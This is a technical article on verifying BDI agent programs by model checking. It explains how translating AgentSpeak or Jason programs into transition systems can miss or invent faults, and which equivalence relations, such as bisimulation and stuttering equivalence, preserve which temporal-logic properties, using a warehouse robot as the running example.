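# Matching agent programs to the models used to verify them

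## Agent programs, their semantics and the model a checker explores

Model checking is an automatic method for deciding whether every possible execution of a system has a given property. A model checker takes a finite description of the system and a property written in logic, and explores the description exhaustively. It either confirms the property or returns an execution that breaks it. Researchers have applied the method to agent programs since about 2003. An agent program is code that states an agent's initial beliefs, goals and plans, and a second program, the interpreter, runs it.

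Most model checkers cannot take agent programs as input. Someone has to translate the program into a verification model, a structure of states and transitions, which the checker then explores. The checker's verdict is about this model, and it holds for the running agent only to the extent that the model behaves as the agent does. Matching the model to the agent is harder than the short program text suggests, because the agent's next move depends on how the interpreter works and on plans the agent has only partly carried out.

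### Beliefs, goals and plans

Most of these languages follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. *Model checking agent programming languages* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) describes a BDI agent as having beliefs about itself and its environment, desires (or goals) that represent its long-term aims, and intentions that represent the goals it is currently acting on. The psychological words stand for ordinary data structures. A belief is an entry in a database of logical facts, and an intention is a stack of plans with steps still to run.

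The programmer writes the plans in advance. *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (Bordini, Hübner and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-part plan structure found throughout the whole family of languages. The trigger is the event that makes the plan relevant, such as a new goal. The context is a condition under which the plan may start executing. The body is a sequence of actions and subgoals.

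A warehouse robot with a single plan will serve as the running example. Here is its program in the notation of AgentSpeak, a BDI language that Anand Rao introduced in 1996 and that the Jason platform later extended:

```
!deliver.

+!deliver : not obstacle
    <- load;
       move.
```

The first line gives the robot the initial goal "deliver". The rest is the plan. When the robot acquires the goal "deliver" and does not believe there is an obstacle, it loads and then moves. The condition `not obstacle` is true whenever `obstacle` is missing from the belief base, so a robot with a broken sensor satisfies it.

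### The reasoning cycle

An interpreter runs such a program by repeating a reasoning cycle. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, 2011) defines a version of the AgentSpeak cycle with nine steps: the interpreter processes an incoming message, selects an event, collects the plans relevant to that event, keeps those whose context is true, selects one of them, adds it to the intentions, selects an intention, executes one step of it, and clears whatever has finished. Jason likewise handles one event and executes one action per cycle, according to *Reducing complexity of autonomous control agents for verifiability* (2016).

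The robot's delivery takes two cycles. In the first, the interpreter picks up the event "new goal: deliver", finds the one plan, tests `not obstacle`, adopts the plan and executes `load`. In the second, it executes `move`, finds the plan's body empty and removes the intention.

Suppose that a pallet falls across the aisle while the robot is loading. At the start of the second cycle the robot perceives the pallet, and `obstacle` enters the belief base. This creates a new event, but the robot has no plan for it, so the interpreter drops the event and goes on to the intentions. There it finds a plan with one step left, and the robot moves. The interpreter is working correctly, because it tests a plan's context only when it adopts the plan, and it adopted this one in the first cycle.

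### Configurations and rules

To reason about such behaviour exactly, one needs a written account of what the interpreter may do at each point. An operational semantics supplies it as a set of rules that state which configuration of a program can follow which. A configuration is everything that determines what the program can do next. Vieira and colleagues write it as a tuple ⟨ag, C, M, T, s⟩:

- ag is the program, meaning the current beliefs and the plans;
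- C holds the intentions I, the pending events E and the actions A due for execution;
- M holds incoming and outgoing messages, and the intentions suspended until a reply arrives;
- T holds scratch data for the current cycle, such as the selected event and the selected intention;
- s is the step that the cycle has reached.

Each state in the model must include the robot's remaining plan body as well as its beliefs. The belief base can be identical just before and just after `load`, in which case only the remaining plan body distinguishes the two moments. If the model recorded only beliefs, they would be a single state, from which the robot could load repeatedly without ever moving.

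The rule for executing an action, which Vieira and colleagues call Action, looks like this:

```
                T_ι = i[head ← a; h]
---------------------------------------------------
⟨ag, C, M, T, ExecInt⟩  →  ⟨ag, C', M, T, ClrInt⟩

where   C'_A = C_A ∪ {a}
        C'_I = (C_I \ {T_ι}) ∪ {i[head ← h]}
```

The condition above the line permits the move below it. The condition holds when the cycle has reached the step "execute the intention" and the plan on top of the selected intention T_ι has the action a as its next step, followed by the remaining steps h. The agent can then pass to a configuration in which the set of actions due for execution also contains a, the plan contains only h, and the cycle is at "clear finished intentions". Everything else stays the same. In the robot's first cycle, a is `load` and h is `move`.

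The rule's "head" includes the plan's context, but the condition above the line does not require the context to be true. Only the earlier rule that selects applicable plans tests the context. The robot's move into the pallet therefore follows from the published rules, regardless of what the programmer intended.

A robot built from the same English description can behave differently in another BDI language. *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, by de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues, introduced GOAL, in which an agent's state is just a pair ⟨Σ, Γ⟩ of beliefs and goals, with no half-executed plan. A GOAL agent chooses each action through a rule of the form "if φ holds, do a", and φ must hold at the moment of that action. A robot with `not obstacle` attached to both `load` and `move` would therefore stop in front of the pallet. If someone modelled the AgentSpeak robot as if it followed GOAL's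 semantics, the model would be safe even though the actual robot was not.

### The transition system

The checker explores a transition system. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (Yang and Holvoet, 2024), a paper on a language derived from GOAL, uses a standard definition with seven components: a set of states S, a set of actions Act, a transition relation → of triples (state, action, next state), a set of initial states, a set of final states, a set AP of atomic propositions, and a labelling function L that assigns to each state the propositions true in it. A transition system without the action names is called a Kripke structure.

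An operational semantics already determines a transition system, with configurations as states and rule applications as transitions. It is usually far too detailed to explore as it stands, and the verification model is normally a smaller one. For the robot, take one state per cycle, recorded once the latest percepts have arrived. Assume too that an obstacle can appear only during loading and that it then stays put. Five states suffice:

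| State | Remaining plan steps | Believes obstacle | Last action |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | plan not yet adopted | no | none |
| s1 | move | no | load |
| s2 | move | yes | load |
| s3 | none | no | move |
| s4 | none | yes | move |

The action `load` leads from s0 to s1 or s2. The action `move` leads from s1 to s3 and from s2 to s4. States s3 and s4 each have a loop back to themselves so that every run is infinite, as the usual temporal logics require.

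The fork at s0 is a free, or nondeterministic, choice. Both outcomes are possible, and the model contains no information about how often either occurs. A property must hold whichever outcome occurs. Free choices in agent models often represent the environment, as here, but they can also represent decisions inside the interpreter. In AgentSpeak, the programmer supplies the functions that select an event, a plan and an intention. A model that leaves these selections open can have runs that the program, with its particular functions, never produces.

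A probabilistic choice, unlike a free one, gives each outcome a probability. Suppose warehouse records show that an obstacle appears in one loading out of ten. The transition from s0 to s1 then has probability 0.9, and the transition from s0 to s2 has probability 0.1. The result is a discrete-time Markov chain (DTMC), which consists of a set of states, an initial distribution, labels as before, and a function P that gives, for each pair of states, the probability of passing from the first to the second. The probabilities out of each state sum to 1. When asked whether the robot can ever move while it believes there is an obstacle, the checker answers "yes" for the free version. For the Markov chain, it can compute the probability that this happens, which is 0.1.

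A DTMC has only probabilistic choices. A Markov decision process also has free choices, and its probabilities become definite only once these are settled. A policy settles them by assigning an action to each state, which produces a DTMC, as *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) sets out. It would be a mistake to assign 0.5 to each branch of a free two-way choice merely because nobody knows the frequencies, since that would add an assumption about the warehouse to the model.

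### Always, eventually, next

Stating properties of runs requires a logic that can refer to time. In linear temporal logic (LTL), a formula is true or false of a single infinite run, and a system satisfies the formula if all its runs do. The basic operators are "next" and "until". "Next p" holds if p is true in the second state of the run, and "p until q" holds if q becomes true at some point and p is true at every state before it. *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) shows how to define the other two common operators from these. "Eventually p" is "true until p", and "always p" is "not eventually not p".

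The robot's system has two runs, s0 s1 s3 s3 … and s0 s2 s4 s4 …. "Eventually the last action is move" and "Next, the last action is load" hold on both. "Always, it is not the case that the last action is move and the robot believes there is an obstacle" fails, because the second run reaches s4. Dennis and colleagues add operators to LTL for such statements about agents, including B(ag, f) for "agent ag believes f" and A(ag, f) for "the last action to change the environment was f, by ag". Computation tree logic (CTL) can also express that something happens on at least one run. Probabilistic CTL (PCTL) can put bounds on the probability that it happens.

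"Next" needs more care than the other two because its truth depends on what the model counts as one step. If each of the nine steps of the AgentSpeak cycle were a separate state, "next, the last action is load" would be false at the start, though the robot would behave the same way. What counts as a whole cycle also varies. Under the rules of Vieira and colleagues, a subgoal in a plan body takes a cycle, whereas the interpreter of Bordini and colleagues keeps reasoning within the same cycle until it finds an action to execute. Leslie Lamport argued for abandoning the operator because it is incompatible with leaving irrelevant detail out of a system description, and *Reactive Temporal Logic* (2020) follows his advice.

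### How the checker searches

To check an LTL formula, the checker looks for a run that violates it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) gives the standard procedure. The checker negates the formula and translates the negation into a Büchi automaton, a finite machine that accepts exactly the infinite runs on which the negation is true. It then combines the automaton with the model, so that the two advance together, and searches the combination for a reachable cycle that passes through an accepting state. Such a cycle is a counterexample, and if none exists, the property holds in the model. For the robot's safety property, the checker would return the path s0, s2, s4 and the loop at s4, which would show an engineer how the violation happens.

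The checker records each state it explores and stops following a path when it reaches a state already recorded. If there are finitely many states, every path eventually reaches one, so the search ends. But nothing built into an agent program limits the number of states. If the robot numbered its deliveries and stored the latest number as a belief, every delivery would produce a new configuration, and the search could go on for ever. Dennis and colleagues therefore assume that each run has only finitely many different states. Their tool also lets developers mark counters and similar data for the checker to ignore when it compares states, which is harmless only if the agent's behaviour does not depend on them.

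### From program text to verdict

A chain of descriptions connects the robot's few lines of code to a verdict about them. The language's written semantics defines what the program text means, and an interpreter implements that semantics and runs the agent. A generator produces a transition system, an encoder writes it out as an input file, and the checker reads the file. Yang and Holvoet use an smv file for the checker NuSMV or a pm file for Storm, which handles probabilities. Some tools have a shorter chain. AJPF, the checker that Dennis and colleagues built, explores the program code that the agent will run, which *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) stresses as a benefit.

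A mismatch can enter at each link, and several have been documented. The published semantics may leave things out. Vieira and colleagues omit plan failure for clarity, so if the robot faces an obstacle at the very start, their rules discard the delivery event, whereas a practical interpreter would normally start failure handling. The interpreter may depart from the semantics. Dennis and colleagues implemented a variant of GOAL's published rules and had not proved the two equivalent, though they thought a proof feasible. The generated model may also depart from the interpreter. Yang and Holvoet (2025), in *Bridging the Semantic Gap in vGOAL for Verifiable Autonomous Decision-Making*, found that their own interpreter and model-checking framework defined the next program state differently. Further along, an encoder can drop a label or merge two states, and the meaning of "next" in a formula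 depends on what counts as a step in the input file.

Yang and Holvoet (2024) name three obstacles to model checking agent languages: a faithful semantic mapping between programs and models, efficient model generation and efficient checking. In their experiments with three warehouse robots, the model with one delivery goal per robot had 1,799 states and took about 90 seconds to generate and under 2 seconds to check with NuSMV. With three goals per robot, it had 45,743 states and took almost seven hours to generate and about 24 minutes to check.

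Easing one obstacle can make another worse. A checker can save time by storing less in each state or by examining the program less often. Dennis and colleagues take the second approach, generally checking properties only at the end of a whole reasoning cycle. Such a check misses anything that becomes true and then false again within one cycle.

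## What it means for a model to match a program

Every verification model leaves something out, and whether the omission matters depends on the property being checked. A model is faithful for a kind of property if it agrees with the program on every property of that kind. Researchers establish this by relating states of the program to states of the model, using several kinds of relation that preserve different properties.

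### A model that misses the fault

Take the warehouse robot again, and record two facts about each state: whether the robot believes there is an obstacle (`obstacle`), and whether its last action was `move` (`moved`). The program's five states then look like this, with the pallet falling on the second line:

```
s0 { }  --load-->  s1 { }         --move-->  s3 {moved}            (repeats)
s0 { }  --load-->  s2 {obstacle}  --move-->  s4 {moved, obstacle}  (repeats)
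```

Suppose a modeller treats the whole plan as one atomic step. Percepts then enter the model only when the robot chooses a plan, because that is when the interpreter tests the context.

```
m0 { }  --load; move-->  m1 {moved}  (repeats)
```

The property to check is "the robot never moves while believing there is an obstacle", or "always, not both `moved` and `obstacle`". The checker visits two states in the model, finds that neither has both labels, and reports that the property holds. The property fails in the program, as before, on the run s0, s2, s4.

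The interpreter tests the context only once, as the modeller assumed. But the atomic step also removed the point between `load` and `move` at which a new belief can arrive. If the modeller had let percepts arrive once more after the delivery, the model would have had a third state, {moved, obstacle}, and the checker would have found the violation.

### Trace inclusion and simulation

A trace is the sequence of labels along a run. The program has two traces, one for each line of the diagram. Trace inclusion is the requirement

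```
Traces(program) ⊆ Traces(model)
```

A model matches a program if every sequence of labels an observer could see during a run of the program also appears in some run of the model. The atomic model fails this test because none of its runs produces the label `obstacle`, which the program can produce.

Abate, Blanco and colleagues (2019), in *Trace-Relating Compiler Correctness and Secure Compilation*, use the same requirement for compilers, with the compiled code in place of the agent program and the source code in place of the model. They note that the requirement is equivalent to preserving all trace properties, where a trace property is any set of permitted traces. If all the model's traces are permitted and the program's traces are among them, the program's traces are permitted too. For the other direction, consider the property that permits exactly the model's traces. The model satisfies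 it, so if every property carries over, the program satisfies it as well, which is trace inclusion. LTL formulas are trace properties, so under trace inclusion, whatever the checker proves about the model with "always", "eventually" or "next" also holds for the program.

Whole runs are awkward to compare, and a simulation allows the comparison to proceed one step at a time. It is a relation R between program states and model states that relates the initial states and satisfies two conditions whenever s R m:

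1. s and m have the same labels;
2. if the program can go from s to s', the model can go from m to some m' with s' R m'.

In *Equivalence-Checking on Infinite-State Systems*, Kučera and Jančar describe simulation as a game. An attacker moves a token along the program's transitions, and a defender must answer each move with a matching move in the model. The model simulates the program if the defender can keep answering forever. For the robot, the attacker moves from s0 to s2 and wins immediately, because m0 has no transition to a state labelled {obstacle}.

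If a model simulates the program, every trace of the program is also a trace of the model. Some branching-time properties also carry over from the model to the program, namely those in ACTL*, the fragment of CTL* that quantifies only over all runs. *Skeleton Abstraction for Universal Temporal Properties* (2021) gives this result as a lemma.

Claims that some run exists do not carry over to a program from a model that merely simulates it. *The Modal Logic of Abstraction Refinement* (Piribauer and Zschuppe, 2026) gives the example of a counter that goes up or down by 1 at each step. A coarse abstraction of the counter has a path of exactly three steps that ends at zero, but a finer abstraction has no such path. Similarly, if a model merely simulates a robot, proving that the model can always get back to its charger does not show that the robot can.

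### False alarms and missed faults

The usual way to obtain a simulating model is to merge states. Piribauer and Zschuppe define this construction as grouping states that have the same labels and adding a transition from one group to another whenever a state in the first has a transition to a state in the second. The result is an over-approximation, a model that allows every run of the program and possibly others.

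In the robot program, s0 and s1 have the same labels and differ only in the remaining plan steps. Merging them into one state a gives this model:

```
a { }  --load-->  a { }
a { }  --load-->  s2 {obstacle}  --move-->  s4 {moved, obstacle}  (repeats)
a { }  --move-->  s3 {moved}     (repeats)
```

Both runs of the program satisfy the property "eventually the robot moves". The model has a further run that loops at state a forever, so the checker reports a violation. This is a false alarm, because the program can go from s0 to s1 only once, and from s1 it can only move. The same model also violates the property "the robot never moves while believing there is an obstacle". This violation is real, because the run the checker returns, a, s2, s4, corresponds to the program's run s0, s2, s4.

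The checker's output doesn't show whether the program can actually produce a counterexample, so someone has to replay each one on the program. *Verification of agent knowledge in dynamic access control policies* (2014) makes this point for models that also represent what agents know. If the replay fails, the merged states that caused the false run have to be split and the model checked again. *Invariant Checking for SMT-based Systems with Quantifiers* (2024) reports that most abstraction-based algorithms automate this loop, which is called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. In the robot example, one split restores the original five states, but the loop may never finish for a program with infinitely many states.

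An under-approximation contains only some of the program's runs. Any violation found in it is real, but a pass doesn't rule out violations in the missing runs. The atomic model is an under-approximation because, ignoring one repeated { } at the start, it has only the harmless one of the program's two traces. Engineers sometimes under-approximate on purpose. *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* gives the example of bounded model checking, in which the checker follows paths only up to a fixed length. This is a sensible way to look for bugs, but a safety claim needs a model that includes all of the program's runs, even if it also includes extra ones.

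Some formalisms keep both kinds of approximation in one structure. Piribauer and Zschuppe cite systems with "may" transitions, which over-approximate the program, and "must" transitions, which under-approximate it. Related three-valued logics use the values "true", "false" and "don't know".

### Bisimulation

Trace inclusion does not detect differences in when a choice is made. Suppose two robots load and then leave by the left or the right aisle. Robot A chooses an aisle while loading, and robot B chooses after loading. They have the same traces, but the statement "after loading, both aisles are still open to the robot", which CTL can express, is true only of B.

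A bisimulation is a simulation that also satisfies the reverse condition:

3. if the model can go from m to m', the program can go from s to some s' with s' R m'.

Each system can now match every move of the other. In the game, the attacker may choose in every round which system to move in. This condition is stronger than a simulation in each direction. Suppose robot C behaves like B, except that it sometimes commits to the left aisle while loading. Each robot can match everything the other does, but only C can reach a loaded state from which it cannot take the right aisle.

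*Computation Tree Logic for Synchronization Properties* (2016) describes bisimulation as the distinguishing power of CTL with "next", which means that two states of a finite system satisfy the same formulas if and only if they are bisimilar. Checking CTL properties on a bisimilar model therefore raises no false alarms and misses no faults. Yang and Holvoet use bisimulation as their standard of equivalence for vGOAL.

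Probabilistic models need a further condition, because two Markov chains can have the same transitions but different probabilities. Under the probabilistic bisimulation that Yang and Holvoet define, related states must also have the same probability of moving into each class of equivalent states. The robot's chain with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 therefore does not match a chain with probabilities 0.5 and 0.5.

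### Ignoring internal steps

Bisimulation is often too strict for agent programs. An interpreter may take nine small steps where the model takes one, and no bisimulation that counts every step can relate the two. In *Verifying Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Programs*, Doan, Yao and colleagues (2014) reject bisimulation as a way to compare programs in different languages, because the same behaviour may need a different number and type of internal operations in each language.

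They use weak bisimulation instead. It divides steps into external actions and internal steps, and compares states through a function `observe` that returns the meaningful part of a state. A relation R is a weak bisimulation if the following hold whenever s R m:

1. observe(s) = observe(m);
2. if s has an internal step to s', then m can reach some m' with s' R m' in zero or more internal steps;
3. if s has an external action a to s', then m can reach some m' with s' R m' along a path whose only external action is a;
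4. conditions 2 and 3 also hold with the program and the model exchanged.

Every state the program can reach has a corresponding state in the model with the same observation. If "always p" holds in the model, it therefore also holds in the program, provided p concerns a single observation. Formulas with "next" may not carry over, because an extra internal step repeats a state. *Events in Property Patterns* notes that such repetition can change the value of "next a" but never that of "always a". Many specifications therefore omit "next", as the property language of AJPF does. But according to *Events in Property Patterns*, LTL without "next" cannot express events, such as the moment at which a belief changes. One could keep only the "next" formulas that repetition does not affect, but deciding whether a formula is one of them is PSPACE-complete, which in practice means it takes a lot of computation.

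Weak bisimulation also loses properties that contain no "next". Suppose `observe` returns one belief about a delivery, and all belief updates are internal steps:

```
program:  start --> checked --> done (repeats)      start --> done (repeats)
model:    start --> checked --> done (repeats)
```

If we relate the states that hold the same belief, the program's shortcut from `start` to `done` has a match, because the model can get from `start` to `done` in two internal steps. Every other step matches one for one, so the two are weakly bisimilar. Yet "eventually the robot believes that it has checked the aisle" is true of the model and false of the program. In *Divergence-Preserving Branching Bisimilarity*, Luttik (2020) reports a general result by Graf and Sifakis that no temporal logic with an "eventually" operator distinguishes exactly the same processes as weak bisimulation. Luttik explains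 that this is because weak bisimulation takes too little account of the states in the middle of an internal computation.

Stuttering equivalence takes account of intermediate states. The definition in *Generalizing the Paige-Tarjan Algorithm by Abstract Interpretation* requires a symmetric relation R between states with the same labels. If s R m and s has a step to s', there must be a finite path from m, possibly of length zero, to a state related to s', and s must be related to every earlier state on the path. The delivery example fails this test because the model's path from `start` to `done` passes through `checked`, which is not equivalent to `start`.

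Even this definition does not account for endless internal activity, which the literature calls divergence. Suppose the robot can recompute its route any number of times between `load` and `move`, and the model omits the recomputing. The relation still holds, but "eventually the robot moves" is true of the model and false of the program, because the program has a run in which the robot recomputes forever. An engineer who considers that run unrealistic can exclude it only by adding an explicit assumption.

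A stricter, divergence-sensitive version requires that if an execution from one state can stay forever among states equivalent to it, an execution from its partner can too. van Glabbeek, Luttik and Trčka (2009), in *Computation Tree Logic with Deadlock Detection*, prove that two states are equivalent in this stricter sense exactly when they satisfy the same formulas of CTL* without "next". CTL* contains both LTL and CTL, so this is the relation to aim for when a checker's properties avoid "next".

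A stuttering simulation, which requires a match in only one direction, is sometimes enough. *Invariant Checking for SMT-based Systems with Quantifiers* notes that it preserves reachability even when the paths differ in length. If the program can reach a bad state, so can the model, so a proof that the model never reaches one also holds for the program. This guarantee does not extend to "eventually" properties. Such a property fails when some run never reaches the goal, and describing that run requires the "globally" operator. *Computing Stuttering Simulations* (2009) finds that the relation preserves existential formulas only if they use neither "next" nor "globally".

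Van Glabbeek and colleagues conclude that divergence-sensitive equivalence is not safe under parallel composition, meaning that matching each agent separately does not guarantee a match for the whole system. CTL* without "next" cannot distinguish an agent that has stopped from one that spins internally forever, at least under the common convention of giving every stopped state a loop to itself, as with the robot's s3 and s4. But a second agent running in parallel can always get a turn beside the stopped agent, and may never get one beside the spinning agent. A finer relation, which van Glabbeek and Weijland introduced and Luttik surveys under the name divergence-preserving branching bisimilarity, separates the two cases and restores the guarantee. Algorithms can decide it efficiently for finite processes.

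### Choosing what to observe

All these relations depend on what they compare and when. For Jason programs, the `observe` function of Doan and colleagues returns the agent's beliefs, relevant events and unfinished intentions in the message-processing phase that opens each cycle, and an empty observation in all other phases. The comparison therefore misses any belief that appears and disappears within one cycle. The atomic robot model would still fail, because at the start of the second cycle the program has the belief `obstacle` and an unfinished intention, and the model has no matching state.

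If `observe` instead returns only whether the robot has moved, and `load` counts as internal, then states s0, s1 and s2 all match m0, and s3 and s4 match m1. The atomic model is then weakly bisimilar to the program, and even stuttering equivalent in the divergence-sensitive sense. A paper could truthfully say that the model is equivalent to the program, even though the robot would still drive at the pallet. In the extreme case, where `observe` is constant and every action is internal, any two systems are weakly bisimilar.

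Abate and colleagues describe the same danger for compilers. They allow the traces of source and compiled code to differ in form and link them by a chosen relation. If the relation links every source trace to every target trace, every compiler counts as correct. Less obviously, the same is true if the relation links two traces whenever some program produces the first and its compiled version produces the second.

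Their remedy is to work out what a given relation guarantees. Applied to agents, this means starting with the property the program should have and collecting the model traces whose related program traces *all* have it. The checker must then show that every trace of the model is in this set. For the robot, suppose two traces are related if they agree on whether the robot has moved, ignoring repetitions. The atomic model's only trace is then related to program traces both with and without an obstacle, so it falls outside the set, and the equivalence does not support the safety claim.

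### Why no procedure can decide the match

For Turing-complete languages, no tool can take any agent program and any model and always report correctly whether they match. A small agent program is enough to prove this.

A Minsky machine is a list of numbered instructions, each of which adds 1 to a counter, or subtracts 1, or jumps if the counter is zero. With two counters, such a machine can compute whatever any computer can. An agent language can imitate it if beliefs can hold numbers of any size and plans can set new goals. Each instruction becomes one or two plans, and the halting instruction becomes a move:

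```
+!step(3) : counter1(N)
    <- -counter1(N); +counter1(N+1);
       !step(4).

+!step(halt)
    <- move.
```

We can compare this program with a model that has a single state, labelled { }, with a loop back to itself, observing only `moved`. If the machine never halts, the program runs forever without moving, and relating all its states to the model's one state gives a bisimulation. If the machine halts, the program reaches a state labelled `moved`, and even trace inclusion fails. A procedure that decided any of the relations above for arbitrary programs would therefore decide whether an arbitrary Minsky machine halts, which no procedure can do.

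Some of the relations are undecidable even for much weaker systems. *Branching Bisimilarity Checking for PRS* (2014) cites a proof by Mayr that weak bisimilarity is undecidable for a restricted class of one-counter nets, which have a finite control and a single counter that they cannot test for zero. Checking properties of the program directly, without a model, can also be undecidable. *On the Verification of Belief Programs* (2022) concerns programs in a probabilistic variant of the agent language Golog, for which the verification problem is undecidable.

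The result rules out a general procedure, but a proof is still possible for a particular program, or for everything a particular translator produces. Doan and colleagues can prove that every Jason or 3APL program is weakly bisimilar to their translation of it, because the translation follows the program's structure.

### What restrictions buy and cost

If a program has finitely many configurations, a tool can in principle build its whole transition system and decide every relation in this section. Kučera and Jančar list the usual sources of infinite state spaces: counters, stacks, channels and queues without a size limit, and systems meant to work for any number of participants. Limiting each of these makes the state space finite, but the result then holds only within those limits. A proof for queues of at most five messages covers the deployed agent only if its queues can never hold more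 than five. If the agent discards a sixth message, the model has to discard it too.

*Bounded Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2015) allows infinitely many possible objects but bounds the number of facts that hold at any one time. This makes verifying an expressive class of temporal properties decidable, because the problem reduces to checking a finite transition system. The problem is EXPTIME-complete, so the worst-case running time grows exponentially. An agent can stay within such a bound by forgetting old facts, and the paper includes patterns for fading memory. For agent programs, however, the whole program configuration must stay bounded, not just the beliefs. A plan that keeps setting subgoals can accumulate unfinished steps without limit while the beliefs stay the same.

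Bounded goals can also save time. Yang and Holvoet offer a quick search for errors that assumes each agent has only finitely many different goals. In their warehouse, a robot may receive a long list of deliveries, but only two kinds exist. The search first checks each robot alone, with repeated goals mostly removed, and then checks the robots together with one goal each, which for three robots and two kinds of goal means at most eight combinations. They prove that any error the search finds makes the specification unsound, but not that it finds an error in every unsound specification. It could therefore miss faults that arise only when robots are partway through longer lists. In their measurements, giving each of three robots a second copy of the same goal increased the joint model from 1,799 to 8,484 states, which suggests how much the search can leave out.

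## Which description of the language the model should match

Comparing a model with a program requires a definition of what the program does, and most agent languages have more than one. The published rules are one definition. The interpreter that people run is another, and its code settles details the rules leave open and sometimes departs from them. A language may also have a separate interpreter written for verification, such as those built with the Agent Infrastructure Layer (AIL). The same program text can produce different runs under each definition.

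Jason, the main implementation of AgentSpeak, is convenient to study because its developers have published formal rules, a manual and release notes going back to 2004.

### Open choices and default answers

An AgentSpeak configuration formally includes the programmer's functions for selecting an event, a plan and an intention. Vieira and colleagues omit them for readability, reasoning that in principle they don't change at run time. Bordini and Hübner (2007), introducing the language in *Jason*, the platform's manual, leave the functions undefined and treat the choices as nondeterministic.

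A working interpreter needs some way to choose which intention to run next. The manual prints the default Java code for this, and Jason's guide to concurrency confirms that intentions take turns by default, each executing one element of its plan at a time.

| Choice | Published rules | Jason's default |
|---|---|---|
| Event | any pending event | first in the queue |
| Plan | any applicable plan | first in the list |
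| Intention | any intention | first in the queue, in rotation |
| Values for a plan's variables | any that make the context true | first match found |

The last row matters when a context contains a variable. Suppose a plan requires `free(A)`, and the robot believes both `free(left)` and `free(right)`. Under the rules in *Semantics for the Jason Variant of AgentSpeak* (Bordini and Hübner, 2010), the robot has two options. But Jason lists only the first match unless the programmer adds the `all_unifs` annotation to the plan. Without it, even a user-written selection function cannot choose the other aisle.

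### A robot with two applicable plans

Give the warehouse robot a second way to deliver:

```
!deliver.

+!deliver : low_battery
    <- recharge;
       load;
       move.

+!deliver : not obstacle
    <- load;
       move.
```

Suppose the robot starts with a low battery, perceives this, and meets no obstacle. Recharging always works, and the belief `low_battery` disappears before the next action. Both contexts are true when the interpreter handles the goal, so the rules allow two runs:

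```
recharge, load, move     (battery full when the robot moves)
load, move               (battery low when the robot moves)
```

By default, Jason takes the first plan in the list. If the list keeps the order of the program text, as it normally does, the robot always recharges.

Suppose the property to check is "the robot never moves while it believes its battery is low". A model built from the rules has both runs, and the checker returns the one without recharging as a counterexample, which is a false alarm for a robot that uses the default. A model built from the default has only the run with recharging, so the checker correctly reports that the property holds.

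Suppose an engineer replaces the plan-selection function with one that prefers the plan with the fewest steps. The robot then starts moving on a low battery, even though the agent program hasn't changed.

| Model follows | Checker's verdict | Robot with default function | Robot with engineer's function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published rules | property fails | false alarm | real fault |
| Jason's default | property holds | correct | missed fault |

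Proofs from the rules-based model are more likely to remain valid when the selection function changes. For example, "The robot never moves before it has executed `load`" holds on both runs, so it holds whichever of the two plans a selection function returns. Claims that some run exists still don't carry over. The model has a run in which the robot delivers without recharging, but the default robot has no such run.

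Leaving the choice of intention open can also cause false alarms. Suppose the robot has a second goal, to flash a warning light over and over. The rules allow a run in which the interpreter only ever executes the intention for the light, so "eventually the robot moves" fails. Jason's default function rotates through the intentions, so the delivery intention would also run. A modeller could rule out the unfair run by assuming fairness, but then any function that replaces the default would have to be fair too. The default code in Bordini and Hübner's manual includes a comment with an instruction for programmers to make sure that no intention starves.

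### Java code and settings outside the program text

Users can still replace these functions. Jason's current *Class Agent* documentation lists all three as public methods, and the manual shows how to override them in a subclass. Users can also replace the code that updates beliefs from percepts, the code that revises beliefs when a plan changes them, and the test for accepting a message. They can add internal actions, which are Java code that a plan calls by name.

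A proof from the published rules covers a replacement selection function only if the function picks one of the applicable plans. Jason doesn't guarantee this. With the `retrieve` setting, the interpreter calls the user's function even when no plan is applicable, so that the agent can, for example, ask other agents for one. If the robot received a plan consisting only of `move`, it could move without loading first, which would violate the property. The function may also return no plan, which the Jason project's FAQ lists as a separate cause of failure.

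Java code can also store data that the published configuration doesn't contain. Jason creates one object per agent for each internal action, and this object can keep data between calls. A selection function could likewise keep a counter and alternate between the two delivery plans. The robot might then act differently in two deliveries that start with the same beliefs, events and intentions. A model that allows either plan includes both behaviours, but one that reproduces the function exactly needs the counter in its state.

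The effects of internal actions are harder to bound. Each action receives the interpreter's current state as an argument, and the rules for AgentSpeak place no general limit on what the action's Java code does with that state. A modeller has to read the code, or assume a range of possible effects and show that the code stays within it.

A configuration file can change the robot's runs even without any Java. One setting fixes the number of reasoning cycles between perceptions, which is one by default. If an engineer sets it to two, the original warehouse robot can load and move on the same set of percepts. It then detects the fallen pallet only after driving into it, and state s2, in which it has loaded and believes there is an obstacle, no longer occurs. In systems of several agents, each agent by default starts its next cycle as soon as it finishes the last, but another setting, synchronous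 mode, makes all the agents wait for one another. A model in which the agents advance in lockstep matches only the synchronous mode.

The plan annotation `atomic` makes the interpreter stay with one plan until it finishes, without calling the intention-selection function. The plan still takes several cycles, and percepts can arrive between them. A modeller who misread `atomic` and turned a delivery plan into a single step would recreate the model that missed the pallet.

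### When the interpreter departs from the rules

If an interpreter only makes choices that the rules leave open, the rules allow all its runs, so trace properties proved from the rules hold for it. This argument fails if the interpreter does something the rules forbid, and Jason's handling of failed plans is a documented example.

The 2007 manual describes plans that run after a failure, and notes that the formal semantics did not yet cover them. Bordini and Hübner's 2010 paper supplied the rules. It acknowledges that the semantics had fallen behind the features that the developers kept adding, often at users' request. Consider a robot with these plans, where `-!deliver` is the event that the goal "deliver" has failed:

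```
+!shift   <- !deliver; park.
-!shift   <- drive_home.
+!deliver <- load; move.
-!deliver <- unload.
```

Suppose `move` fails, the robot tries to unload, and `unload` fails too. Under the 2010 rules, a failure inside a failure-handling plan makes the interpreter drop the whole intention, so the robot stays where it is. Since version 2.5, according to the FAQ, the interpreter passes the failure down the stack to the nearest goal that has a failure-handling plan. Here that goal is `shift`, and the robot drives home still loaded. A checker could prove from the 2010 rules that the robot never drives after a failed unloading, but that would be false for any robot running version 2.5 or later.

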